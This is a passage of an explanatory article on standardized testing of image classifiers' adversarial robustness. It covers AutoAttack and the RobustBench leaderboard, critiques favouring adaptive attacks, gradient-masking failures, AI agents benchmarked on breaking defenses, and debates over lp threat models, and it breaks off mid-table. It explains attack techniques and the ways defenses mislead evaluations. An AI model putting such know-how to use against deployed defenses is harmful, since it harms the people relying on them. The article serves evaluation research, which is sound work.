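# Standardized tests of adversarial robustness: Francesco Croce, RobustBench and their critics

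## How AutoAttack and RobustBench work, and the case for a standard test

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to give the right answer even when someone has altered its input to make it fail. Researchers have studied it mostly in image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes, where a change too small for a person to notice can change the result. They have proposed many defenses, but testing whether a defense works has proved hard, and two projects have shaped how researchers do it. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that anyone can run on any classifier with the same settings. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defenses by how well they withstand AutoAttack, supplemented by outside evaluations.

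Francesco Croce developed AutoAttack and RobustBench with colleagues during a doctorate under Matthias Hein at the University of Tübingen. The doctorate ran from 2018 to 2023, according to the Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus*. Croce is now an assistant professor at Aalto University and a principal investigator at the ELLIS Institute Finland.

### What robust accuracy means

To a computer an image $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1. A classifier $g$ turns the list into one score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Suppose it correctly puts $x$ in class $y$. An adversarial example is then an image $x'$ for which

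$$\arg\max_k g_k(x') \neq y, \qquad \|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon, \qquad x' \in [0,1]^d.$$

In words, the model gets $x'$ wrong, $x'$ differs from the original image by no more than a budget $\epsilon$ (epsilon), and $x'$ is still a valid image. The difference between the two images is called an lp perturbation, where $p$ determines how to measure its size. With $p = \infty$, the size is the largest change to any single number in the image, and with $p = 2$, it is the Euclidean length of the whole change. A threat model specifies what an attacker may change and what the attacker knows. RobustBench assumes a white-box attacker, who knows everything about the model, including its internals.

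CIFAR-10, the dataset behind most of the results below, consists of colour photographs in ten classes. Each has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so $d$ is 3,072, and image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The usual budget is 8/255 under the l∞ norm, so an attacker may change every value at once, each by up to 8 steps. RobustBench also keeps an l2 ranking with a budget of 0.5, which would allow a change of about 2 steps to every value or 127 steps to a single value.

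Robust accuracy is the share of the $n$ test images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change $\delta$:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_k g_k(x_i+\delta) = y_i \ \text{ for every allowed } \delta\Big].$$

The calculation is difficult because it must cover every image the attacker could produce. Even if the attacker may change colour values only in whole steps, each value can take up to 17 settings, which gives roughly $10^{3780}$ candidate images for one photograph. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, so no efficient general method for it is known.

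So researchers search for adversarial examples instead, using methods called attacks. If an attack finds an adversarial example for an image, the model is not robust on that image. If it finds none, there may be none, or the search may have been poor. The share of images that the model still classifies correctly under attack is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes a defense look better than it is. Other methods prove that no adversarial example exists for certain images, which gives a lower bound, often far below the true robust accuracy. The two bounds are occasionally close. For a model of handwritten digits that Zhang and colleagues trained for such proofs, the proven figure is 93.32% and AutoAttack's is 93.96%.

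### Four attacks with fixed settings

The usual attack before AutoAttack was projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at or near the original image and computes the gradient of a loss, a number that grows as the model comes closer to an error. It then takes a step in the direction that raises the loss, returns to the nearest permitted image if the step went outside the budget, and repeats. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many misleading evaluations to PGD's fixed step size, which the user has to choose, and to its standard loss, cross-entropy.

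Their own version, Auto-PGD or APGD, adjusts the step size as it runs. The first step is $2\epsilon$, wide enough to cross the whole permitted region. The algorithm decides whether to halve the step size at set checkpoints, which fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 in a run of 100. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size was left unchanged at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search resumes from the best image so far. The intervals between checkpoints get shorter so that the search can explore early and refine what it has found later. The user chooses only the number of iterations. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six hand-set versions of PGD on 43 models. With cross-entropy as the loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of them.

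The gradient of the cross-entropy loss can vanish when a model's scores are far apart. Write $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for the scores. The loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y = e^{z_y} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. Suppose the correct class has score 5 and the two other classes have scores 3 and 1. Then $p_y$ is about 0.87 and the loss has a usable gradient. Multiplying all scores by 100 leaves the model's decisions unchanged, but $p_y$ now differs from 1 by only about $10^{-87}$. The computer rounds this difference away and the gradient becomes exactly zero, which gives a gradient-based attack no direction to follow. This is one form of gradient masking, a property of a model that makes gradient-based attacks fail although adversarial examples still exist.

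Croce and Hein's replacement is the Difference of Logits Ratio, or DLR, loss ("logits" being another word for the scores):

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_{\text{wrong}} - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{\text{wrong}}$ is the highest score of any wrong class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. For scores of 5, 3 and 1 it equals −2/4, or −0.5. After multiplication by 100 it equals −200/400, which is again −0.5. Any common factor cancels, so a model's scale has no effect on the attack, and the loss turns positive only when a wrong class has overtaken the right one. The difference can be large in practice. On a model from Atzmon and colleagues (2019), whose gradients were almost all zero until Croce and Hein divided the scores by a constant, APGD with cross-entropy left a robust accuracy of 79.67%. APGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss left 41.16%.

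AutoAttack combines these pieces with two older attacks that Croce had also helped to design:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss, in one run of 100 iterations.
- APGD with the targeted DLR loss, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class at a time. It tries nine target classes, which on CIFAR-10 is all of them.
- Targeted FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. At each step it treats the boundary between the correct class and the target class as if it were flat.
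- Square Attack, a black-box attack, meaning that it uses only the model's outputs. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 queries per image, and because it needs no gradient, a masked gradient does not stop it.

The four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. The table shows how this worst-case rule affects the robust accuracy (in per cent) of four CIFAR-10 models at a budget of 8/255. The models come from Madry and colleagues (2018), Wang and Zhang (2019), Chan and colleagues (2020) and Pang and colleagues (2020). Most strong defenses still follow Madry and colleagues' method of adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples.

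| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | Combined | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Wang and Zhang | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 66.9 |
| Chan and colleagues | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| Pang and colleagues | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |

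Combining the attacks gains little on the Madry model. The best single attack leaves 4,428 of the 10,000 test images classified correctly and the four together leave 4,404, so the other three attacks add only 24 images. The case for an ensemble is stronger in the other rows. Cross-entropy APGD alone would have put the Pang model's robust accuracy at 89.48% when it was actually zero, and neither FAB nor Square Attack alone would have revealed the collapse in the Chan model's accuracy. Across all the models Croce and Hein tested, the targeted DLR attack was always less than 12 points worse than the best of the four, while each of the others was at least 59 points worse on at least one model.

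### What the 2020 study found

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent conference papers, 43 of them built for l∞ robustness and 6 for l2. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the paper had published for all but one model. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. For the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, and the original team had used PGD with 180 restarts, which takes far more computation. Croce and Hein also tested nine settings of randomized defenses, averaging the gradient over 20 draws to cope with the noise, and every robust accuracy was lower than published.

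There are some reasons to be cautious about these counts. Croce and Hein were testing their own tool and retrained some networks from released code, several teams never answered their request for models, and some of the published figures covered only part of the test set. These problems do not weaken the main finding much. Anyone can feed an adversarial image to the model and see the wrong answer, so readers can accept a lower figure for a given model without trusting whoever ran the attack.

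The study also changed the ranking of the defenses, so a reader who chose one by its published accuracy would have chosen the wrong one. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, a defense by Zhang and Xu had the highest published robust accuracy, at 68.7%. Under AutoAttack its accuracy was 36.45%, which put it in seventeenth place, below the Madry model, which was then two years old.

### The argument for a common test

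That confusion is the main argument for standardization. In the RobustBench paper, Croce, Hein and six co-authors counted more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples and wrote that it was often unclear which defenses improved robustness and which only defeated the usual attacks. Guidelines for careful evaluation had existed since 2019, but Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow them could go wrong. They blamed the lack of a protocol that works on new defenses without being tuned to each one.

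The obvious alternative to a standard test is an adaptive attack, designed for a particular defense with knowledge of how it works. RobustBench does not dispute the value of adaptive attacks, but objects that they take a lot of time and are by definition not standardized, so two defenses may get very different scores because one attacker kept trying for longer. An earlier site, RobustML, collected claims of robustness and relied on outside volunteers to test them, but the tests did not come often enough to keep it current. RobustBench instead runs the same baseline test on every model, independently of the people who submitted the model, and adds adaptive results when somebody supplies them.

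Croce and Hein wanted AutoAttack to become the "minimal test for any new defense", one that a defense must pass before its robustness is worth discussing. They did not present it as the ultimate attack.

Even a minimal test gives comparable results only if it works about equally well on every model, so RobustBench restricts which models it accepts. A model must have generally nonzero gradients. For example, if a network first rounds its inputs to a few coarse levels, the gradient vanishes, and the remaining attacks are either weaker or must be adapted to the model by hand. A model must also contain no randomness. A random model may classify the same image differently on each run, which changes what robust accuracy means, and the noise in its gradient weakens standard attacks. A model also must not run an optimization loop while it classifies, because computing a gradient through such a loop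 is very difficult or takes an enormous amount of computation. In the experience of RobustBench's creators, most defenses that break these rules make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

They acknowledge that the restrictions create a "potential bias" in the leaderboard, but say they prefer reliable scores to accepting every defense. They also promise to lift the restrictions once somebody finds a dependable standard test for the excluded kinds. The ban on randomness seems the most serious of the three because it excludes randomized smoothing, a family of defenses with mathematical guarantees. Nearly all the leading entries are variants of adversarial training, but because the leaderboard excludes several rival approaches, it cannot show by itself that nothing else works. The 2020 study did include randomized defenses, though, and adversarial training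 did best there too.

As further safeguards beyond the rules, AutoAttack prints a warning when its result looks doubtful, and the leaderboard records the lowest robust accuracy that any evaluation has found for a model. Croce and his coauthors discuss the choice of threat model only briefly, calling robustness to small lp perturbations necessary but not sufficient.

### Where the leaderboard stands

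In May 2026, the package page that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues keep for *RobustBench* still carried the text of an April 2025 release. Its CIFAR-10 table for l∞ perturbations of 8/255 lists 75 defended models, with robust accuracies from 41.44% to 73.71%. For comparison, the table includes an ordinary network that classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and 0.00% under attack.

The top-ranked model comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. It scores almost 30 points higher than the Madry model of 2018, but training it took 300 million synthetic images, compared with the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolate that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much computing power is added.

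At least two papers report higher scores. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) added a step to a finished network that replaces internal values close to their average with the average, and reported that AutoAttack accuracy rose from 73.71% to 75.28%. RobustBench lists their model second, at 73.10%, probably because some attack outside AutoAttack lowered its accuracy further. If so, the extra step has shown no gain over the leading model. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports 74.97% under AutoAttack for a different type of network. RobustBench's table does not include that model.

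RobustBench looks dormant, though nobody has formally closed it, and new entries seem to have stopped. Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, recorded the last change to RobustBench's code on 31 March 2025 and the last release on 11 April 2025. Its data from that September showed the repository still open, with six unresolved issues. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 models on the full version of the same CIFAR-10 ranking, none published after 2024. RobustBench's 73.71% is therefore better read as the best listed result of spring 2025 than as the state of the art at the end of 2026.

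## Can a fixed set of attacks be trusted?

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every model. A defense could therefore score well by stopping those four, even if a different attack would still find plenty of adversarial examples. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues made the best-known case for designing an attack for each defense instead.

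Tramèr and colleagues took thirteen defenses from three leading machine learning conferences and circumvented every one. Nearly all the teams behind these defenses had already run adaptive attacks of their own, a practice that was almost unknown in 2017. Evaluation had improved a great deal but still overestimated robustness. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had worked on an earlier defense without rethinking it for the new one. Tramèr's team worked out which part of a defense mattered and aimed the simplest attack they could at it, using no new techniques.

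One of the thirteen, by Roth and colleagues (2019), was a detector that rejects an image if random noise shifts the model's scores in an unusual way. Its published detection rate was 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues found adversarial images whose scores resembled those of ordinary photographs. The model misclassified all of them and the detector caught none. AutoAttack does not apply directly to detectors, so it could not have exposed this failure.

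Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defenses for variety and skipped any that they expected to fail in the same way as another, so thirteen out of thirteen is not a failure rate for defenses in general. Some of their attacks also succeeded only in part. For example, they reduced the robust accuracy of a defense by Yin and colleagues (2020) from 55% to 37%. But the findings look solid, since twelve of the thirteen teams behind the defenses replied and confirmed them.

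### The argument against any fixed attack

Tramèr and colleagues drew an informal "no-free-lunch-theorem" from these cases: for any proposed attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. For example, rounding an undefended network's final scores very finely hardly ever changes a decision, so the adversarial examples remain, but the gradient becomes zero or undefined and a simple gradient-based attack fails. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot" be automated and that passing an existing attack is only a sanity check. One of their examples was AutoAttack, which had been run on four of the same thirteen defenses. On two of those four, it succeeded only partly, while their own attacks succeeded completely.

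The theorem shows that a non-robust defense could pass AutoAttack, but not that this happens often. RobustBench's admission rules exclude the easiest such defenses to build, including the rounded network, whose gradient is zero.

Overfitting to AutoAttack can happen on purpose, by accident or through selection. A designer who wanted a high rank could study the four attacks and build a model to stop them, though there is no such accusation in the studies discussed here. Accidents are more likely. A designer adds a component for some other reason, it happens to disrupt the attacks, and the designer mistakes the higher score for real robustness. Selection can cause overfitting even without a flawed component. If many teams try many variants and publish the ones that score best, the published models will tend to be those whose robustness AutoAttack overestimates most.

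However, picking the best score from many variants is seriously misleading only if AutoAttack is badly wrong about some of them. Suppose twenty variants all have a true robust accuracy of 60%, and AutoAttack overestimates each by between 0 and 0.5 points. The best score is then at most 60.5%. The size of AutoAttack's errors therefore matters more than the number of people competing.

### A model that met the rules and misled AutoAttack

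The clearest known failure is a defense called k-winners-take-all, by Xiao and colleagues (2020). It changes what each layer of a network passes on to the next. The layer keeps its $k$ largest values and replaces the rest with zero:

$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest values of } y,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Xiao and colleagues chose this function because it makes gradients useless to an attacker. Suppose a layer keeps only its largest value, and its two largest values are 5.00 and 4.99. It passes on the 5.00 and sets the other to zero. A tiny change to the image that raises the second value to 5.01 makes the layer pass on that value instead, so every later layer receives a very different input. The gradient doesn't reflect this jump, because it covers only changes too small to stop the second value from being set to zero.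 Tramèr and colleagues plotted the model's scores around an image and found plateaus separated by sudden jumps. The gradient is accurate within a plateau but can't be used to predict the scores beyond it.

The model still met all three of RobustBench's rules, because its gradients are misleading but not zero, it contains no randomness, and it runs no optimization loop. According to the RobustBench paper by Croce and colleagues, the model's reported robust accuracy was 52.4%, AutoAttack lowered it to 18.50%, and Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one lowered it to 7.40%. Tramèr and colleagues, who give the reported figure as 50.0%, lowered it to 0.16% by averaging the gradient over a neighbourhood of each image. The two teams may have tested slightly different versions of the model, but either result shows that AutoAttack overestimated its robust accuracy by more than 11 points. The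 defense was harmful, since ordinary adversarial training gives the same type of network a robust accuracy of over 40%.

Square Attack, the only black-box attack of the four in AutoAttack, had lowered the accuracy by more than 10 points beyond what the others achieved. Attacks with more knowledge of the model should not do worse, and the 2019 guidelines had already listed this pattern as a warning sign. Croce and colleagues therefore made AutoAttack warn users whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the white-box attacks, which is more than 20 images in a test set of 10,000. When they published, k-winners-take-all was the only entry that triggered the warning.

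The flag can catch only cases where Square Attack succeeds and the other three attacks fail. It would miss a flawed defense that stops all four, so RobustBench also relies on people. Its creators promise to run adaptive attacks on flagged models, and they invite outsiders to submit results for any entry. RobustBench shows these results beside AutoAttack's figure if they are lower. The creators describe AutoAttack and adaptive evaluations as complementary, and say they will replace AutoAttack if another standard attack consistently beats it with a similar amount of computation.

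RobustBench does not treat AutoAttack as a final verdict, which answers most of Tramèr and colleagues' objections to doing so. But RobustBench leaves the hardest cases to volunteers, the same arrangement that had let RobustML fall out of date.

### Croce's own tailored evaluations

Croce has also worked on the other side of this dispute. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examines nine defenses that run an optimization while they classify, either to clean up the image or to adjust the model. RobustBench excludes such defenses. The table gives robust accuracies in per cent on CIFAR-10, at the usual budget of 8/255 except for the defense by Chen and colleagues, which was tested at 2/255. "Model alone" is the underlying network without the test-time step, and the last column gives how many times longer the defense takes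 to classify an image.

| Defense | Reported | Found | Model alone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues (2021) | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Chen and colleagues (2021) | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
| Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021) | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Alfarra and colleagues (2022) | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| Shi and colleagues (2020) | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| Qian and colleagues (2021) | 65.07 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
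| Hwang and colleagues (2021) | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Mao and colleagues (2021) | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| Yoon and colleagues (2021) | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

All nine teams had overestimated their defense. Four of the defenses (Kang, Wu, Hwang and Mao) made the models they were supposed to protect less robust. Yoon and colleagues' method raised an undefended network's robust accuracy from zero to 33.7%, but adversarial training does better with a tiny fraction of the computation at inference.

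The most effective attack differed from one test-time defense to the next, and Croce and colleagues wrote that they could not provide a standard protocol for such defenses. On this class, Croce ended up agreeing with Tramèr and colleagues. They also conceded that RobustBench's restrictions "may unnecessarily limit the development of robust models". However, eight of the nine winning attacks used APGD, the main component of AutoAttack, so only the combination of standard parts had to be tailored to each defense.

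Two of the nine cases show how using a standard test incorrectly can give misleading results. Kang and colleagues added a layer that solves a differential equation to an adversarially trained network. In one of their tests, they ran AutoAttack on the original network and gave the resulting images to the defended one. By default, AutoAttack returns the unaltered photograph when it finds no adversarial example. The original network withstood the attack on more than half of the images, so the defended network received mostly unaltered photographs. When Croce's team repeated this test on 1,000 images, the defense seemed to reach 60.9% robust accuracy. When they instead used the altered images from APGD, including those that had not fooled the original network, the figure was 52.2%.

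AutoAttack itself failed on the defense of Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), which nudges each image so that the model becomes more confident in the class it has already chosen. *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* reports a run of AutoAttack on the full defense, and the 79.2% comes from that run. The same network without the extra step scored 60.53%. But making the model more confident in a decision does not change the decision, and the paper itself notes that any adversarial example for the original network also fools the defended one. By that reasoning, the true figure is at most about 60.5%, which is lower than the 66.6% in the table, and AutoAttack overestimated the defense's robustness by at least 18.7 points.

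They reply that an attacker who knows the whole defense is the least realistic kind, and that the extra step still helps against black-box attacks. Croce's team tested this with an attack that uses only the model's final decision, and accuracy under attack was 66.6% with or without the extra step. The extra step seems to help only against attacks that use the model's scores.

### How large the errors are on admissible models

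Except for k-winners-take-all, these large failures involve models that RobustBench would have excluded. The leaderboard's accuracy depends on how much AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of the models that RobustBench accepts.

In 2021 the error looked negligible for the leading models. For the top three on CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues list AutoAttack figures of 66.58%, 65.88% and 64.64%, and best known figures of 66.56%, 65.87% and 64.58%. The gaps are 0.01 to 0.06 points, or one to six images out of 10,000. However, all three lower figures came from the teams that had built the models, using AutoAttack plus one similar attack.

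Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, offer a broader check. Their method runs with the same settings on every model, so despite its name it is not an adaptive attack in the sense used here. During the run, it learns which starting points work and stops early on images that seem too hard to attack. On each of 47 models, it found a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack, with about a tenth of the computation. The average difference was 0.1 percentage points. The largest was 0.46, on a model with a published accuracy of 77.68% that AutoAttack had already cut to 1.35%. The 47 models did not include k-winners-take-all.

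At least one other automated method found a larger gap. *A Multi-objective Memetic Algorithm for Auto Adversarial Attack Optimization Design*, also from 2022, describes a program that searches for good combinations of existing attacks. Most of its results are within 0.4 points of AutoAttack's. For one network, both methods give a robust accuracy of 35.4% under the l∞ norm, but under the l2 norm AutoAttack apparently gives 50.4% and the search gives 43.4%. The test used only 500 images, so the 7-point difference amounts to 35 images that AutoAttack wrongly counted as robust.

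A more recent case is more awkward for the leaderboard. RobustBench lists MeanSparse below the score that Amini and colleagues reported. If an outside attack lowered the score, then AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of an admissible model by about two points, enough to rank it first instead of second.

The lowest accuracy found by several attacks is still only an upper bound on a model's robustness. Agreement between the attacks is limited evidence that this bound is close to the true value, because most of them work in similar ways. Liu and colleagues' method follows gradients, as do three of AutoAttack's four parts. If a model's gradients cause one of these attacks to miss adversarial examples, they will probably cause the others to miss them too, and all of them will give the same inflated figure.

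A better reason to trust the scores of most entries comes from the critics. For their benchmark *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected published defenses but deliberately included only a few versions of adversarial training. They explain that the dozens of variants differ in how the model is trained, which makes no difference to an attacker. An attack that works on one is very likely to work on the rest. Nearly all the leading RobustBench entries belong to this family, which researchers have attacked for years without finding a large hidden weakness. For these models a fixed test seems good enough, with an error of perhaps a few tenths of a point. A score from a model with an unfamiliar component deserves much less trust, even if the model meets the rules.

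### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a defense with several unfamiliar components. They fed a network several copies of each image at different resolutions, with random noise and small random shifts. They also combined predictions from the network's intermediate layers using a rule called CrossMax, which stops any single layer from dominating the result. Without adversarial training, they reported accuracy under attack of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, using what they called the "RobustBench AutoAttack suite". That would have matched the top three models on CIFAR-10 and beaten the best on CIFAR-100. They also argued that the defense was robust because images altered to raise the score of some class looked like that class to a person, which is typical of robust models.

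Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, including Croce, Hein, Carlini and Tramèr, re-evaluated one defense in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024). They trained it with its released code and measured 62% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. Attacks tailored to the defense reduced these figures to 11% and 14%. The team used only 100 test images, so the figures are uncertain by a few points, but the 51-point gap on CIFAR-10 is far larger than that. The defense's randomness and its CrossMax aggregation had both masked the gradients.

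Zhang and colleagues also applied a test that could have exposed the problem earlier. It retrains a model's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then checks whether the attack finds it. The correct result is therefore known in advance, which is not the case when comparing two attacks. The original evaluation found adversarial examples for only 60% of the images.

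RobustBench's rules would have excluded the defense because its output varies from run to run. But the rules only restrict which defenses enter the ranking, so Fort and Lakshminarayanan could still run AutoAttack and compare their result with the leaderboard, as several of the teams with test-time defenses had done. The rules might also have admitted a close variant of this defense. If the random choices were fixed in advance, the model would be deterministic and would seem to meet all three rules, but CrossMax would still mislead gradients.

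The episode also shows that tailored attacks can introduce coding errors. Fort found a bug in the first version of the re-evaluation that allowed changes up to ten times larger than the budget, which made the defense look even worse than it was. Writing custom code for each defense creates more chances for such mistakes, whereas hundreds of people have used AutoAttack's code. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the adversarial images and checking them with a separate program.

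### Can AI agents do the tailoring?

When Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, they had in mind tools that treat every defense alike. An AI agent could instead design an attack for each defense. Carlini and colleagues, a team that includes Tramèr and one of RobustBench's creators, built *AutoAdvExBench* to measure how well agents can do this. The agent receives a defense's paper and code and must produce images that fool the defense. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defenses from real research projects and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course.

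The best agent on the real defenses succeeded on 21% of them and on 54% of the course exercises. Another agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded on 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defenses. Messy research code seems to explain much of the gap between the exercises and the real defenses. Giving the agents a published attack on the same defense did not help them significantly. Even the 21% may overstate their skill at tailoring attacks to a defense, since Carlini and colleagues note that general black-box attacks can break many of these defenses.

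These results date from March 2025 and are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026. *Claudini* (2026), published a year after them, still cited 21% and 75% as the best results on the benchmark, but it also reported that agents had begun to write new, state-of-the-art algorithms for attacking language models.

A capable agent designing adaptive attacks would largely remove RobustBench's objection that such attacks take too much time. Scores would still not be fully comparable, because the agent, like a human researcher, might have better luck against one defense than another. Its successful attacks would be easy to verify, but a failure would still show only that this agent had not found a working attack.

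## Are small lp perturbations the right threat to measure?

Even an attack that never missed an adversarial example would measure only a model's robustness to small lp perturbations. Critics give three reasons to doubt that this is worth measuring. Real attackers can do much more than make small changes to pixel values. An lp norm is a poor guide to whether two images look the same to a person. Results at one perturbation budget on tiny images may not hold at other budgets, for other kinds of change, or on larger images.

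### What attackers do in practice

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found no compelling example of a real product or service whose attackers would need to make their changes imperceptible. Most attackers have far more freedom. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to keep it watchable, but can crop the picture or re-film a television screen. A spammer can compose an image from scratch as long as it carries the advertisement. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything.

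Papers on defenses often warned that a slightly altered stop sign could make a self-driving car crash. Gilmer and colleagues replied that knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. A safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

Gilmer and colleagues also ran a small experiment on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They tested the best l∞ defense at the time, by Madry and colleagues, which had withstood many attacks within its budget. They changed only the background pixels, so every digit stayed legible, and accuracy under attack fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled the model, after a median of six queries and without access to its internals. These changes were far outside the budget, so they don't contradict Madry's results, but they show that the defense gave little protection against an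 attacker who only needs the digit to stay readable.

An attacker can even submit unaltered images until the model misclassifies one. Many defenses make this easier, because they raise the error rate on such images. On RobustBench, this increase has become small for the best entry. According to the project page of Croce and colleagues, the top-ranked CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 6.32% of unaltered images, compared with 5.22% for the undefended network in the same table.

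In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that real attackers use simple tactics and that security teams have therefore given adversarial defenses low priority. In the slides for their 2023 conference talk, they report searching the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and finding no incident caused by adversarial examples. They also examined phishing pages from a security company's working detector, which could not confidently classify some 9,000 samples in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The team looked closely at a few of the others and found decades-old tricks.

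This sample would miss a page that fooled the detector completely, because the detector would not have been uncertain about it. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they "cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, repeats the claim, but its source is Apruzzese's team, so it adds no independent evidence.

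One of Gilmer's co-authors, Ian Goodfellow, had helped to introduce the lp test. He and his colleagues meant it as an easily scored "toy problem" and hoped its solutions would carry over to other problems. The 2018 paper concludes that the solutions did not seem to carry over. Goodfellow added in a footnote that work on small perturbations can still be useful basic research. The objection seems strong against anyone who presents high robust accuracy as security, but much weaker against someone who wants to know why networks fail where people do not.

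### What people see as the same image

Suppose a CIFAR-10 image is black on the left and white on the right, and the picture shifts one pixel to the right. One pixel in each of the 32 rows turns from white to black, which hardly anyone would notice. But each of those pixels has three colour values, so 96 values change by 255 steps, while the l∞ budget allows only 8. The change has an l2 norm of $\sqrt{96}$, or about 9.8, nearly twenty times the budget of 0.5. Gilmer and colleagues also use a one-pixel shift to show that a barely noticeable change can exceed these budgets, and add that a larger budget would not solve the problem. In this example, an l∞ budget large enough to allow the shift would allow every possible image.

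The budget may be too large for some images. RobustBench uses budgets from earlier research, chosen so that the true class of an image should stay the same. Bartoldson and colleagues checked whether it did for the 2,629 CIFAR-10 images that their top-ranked model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the attacked images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. They found 727 invalid images. For 39% of those, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the model.

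The three people averaged about 64% on the attacked images, 25% lower than on the originals. If they had classified all the other test images correctly, their accuracy on the full set would have been 90.46%, close to the level at which Bartoldson and colleagues expect robust accuracy to stop rising. Excluding the invalid images raises their model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

There were only three raters, all from the research team and so not very independent, and photographs of 32 by 32 pixels are hard to recognize even when unaltered. But even if half of the 727 verdicts were wrong, RobustBench would still be penalizing the model for several hundred images that no longer clearly show their original class. The problem may also grow as models improve, since Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which images made to fool a robust network were more likely to fool people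 too.

### Can a simple detector catch AutoAttack?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that a budget of 8/255 is unrealistically large, because a simple detector can spot the attacked images. They trained a WideResNet, the type of network most leading entries use, without any defense, and it reached 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They then attacked it with AutoAttack and five older methods.

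Their detector uses a Fourier transform, which splits an image into coarse and fine patterns and measures the strength of each. A random forest, a vote among many decision trees, learns from these strengths to tell attacked images from unaltered ones. The table gives the percentage of attacked images the detector missed on CIFAR-10 and on versions of ImageNet at three resolutions. ImageNet is a larger dataset with 1,000 classes.

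| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 32 × 32 | ImageNet, 64 × 64 | ImageNet, 128 × 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient method | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Basic iterative method | 0.00 | 12.67 | 3.33 | 1.33 |
| PGD | 0.00 | 11.67 | 4.33 | 2.67 |
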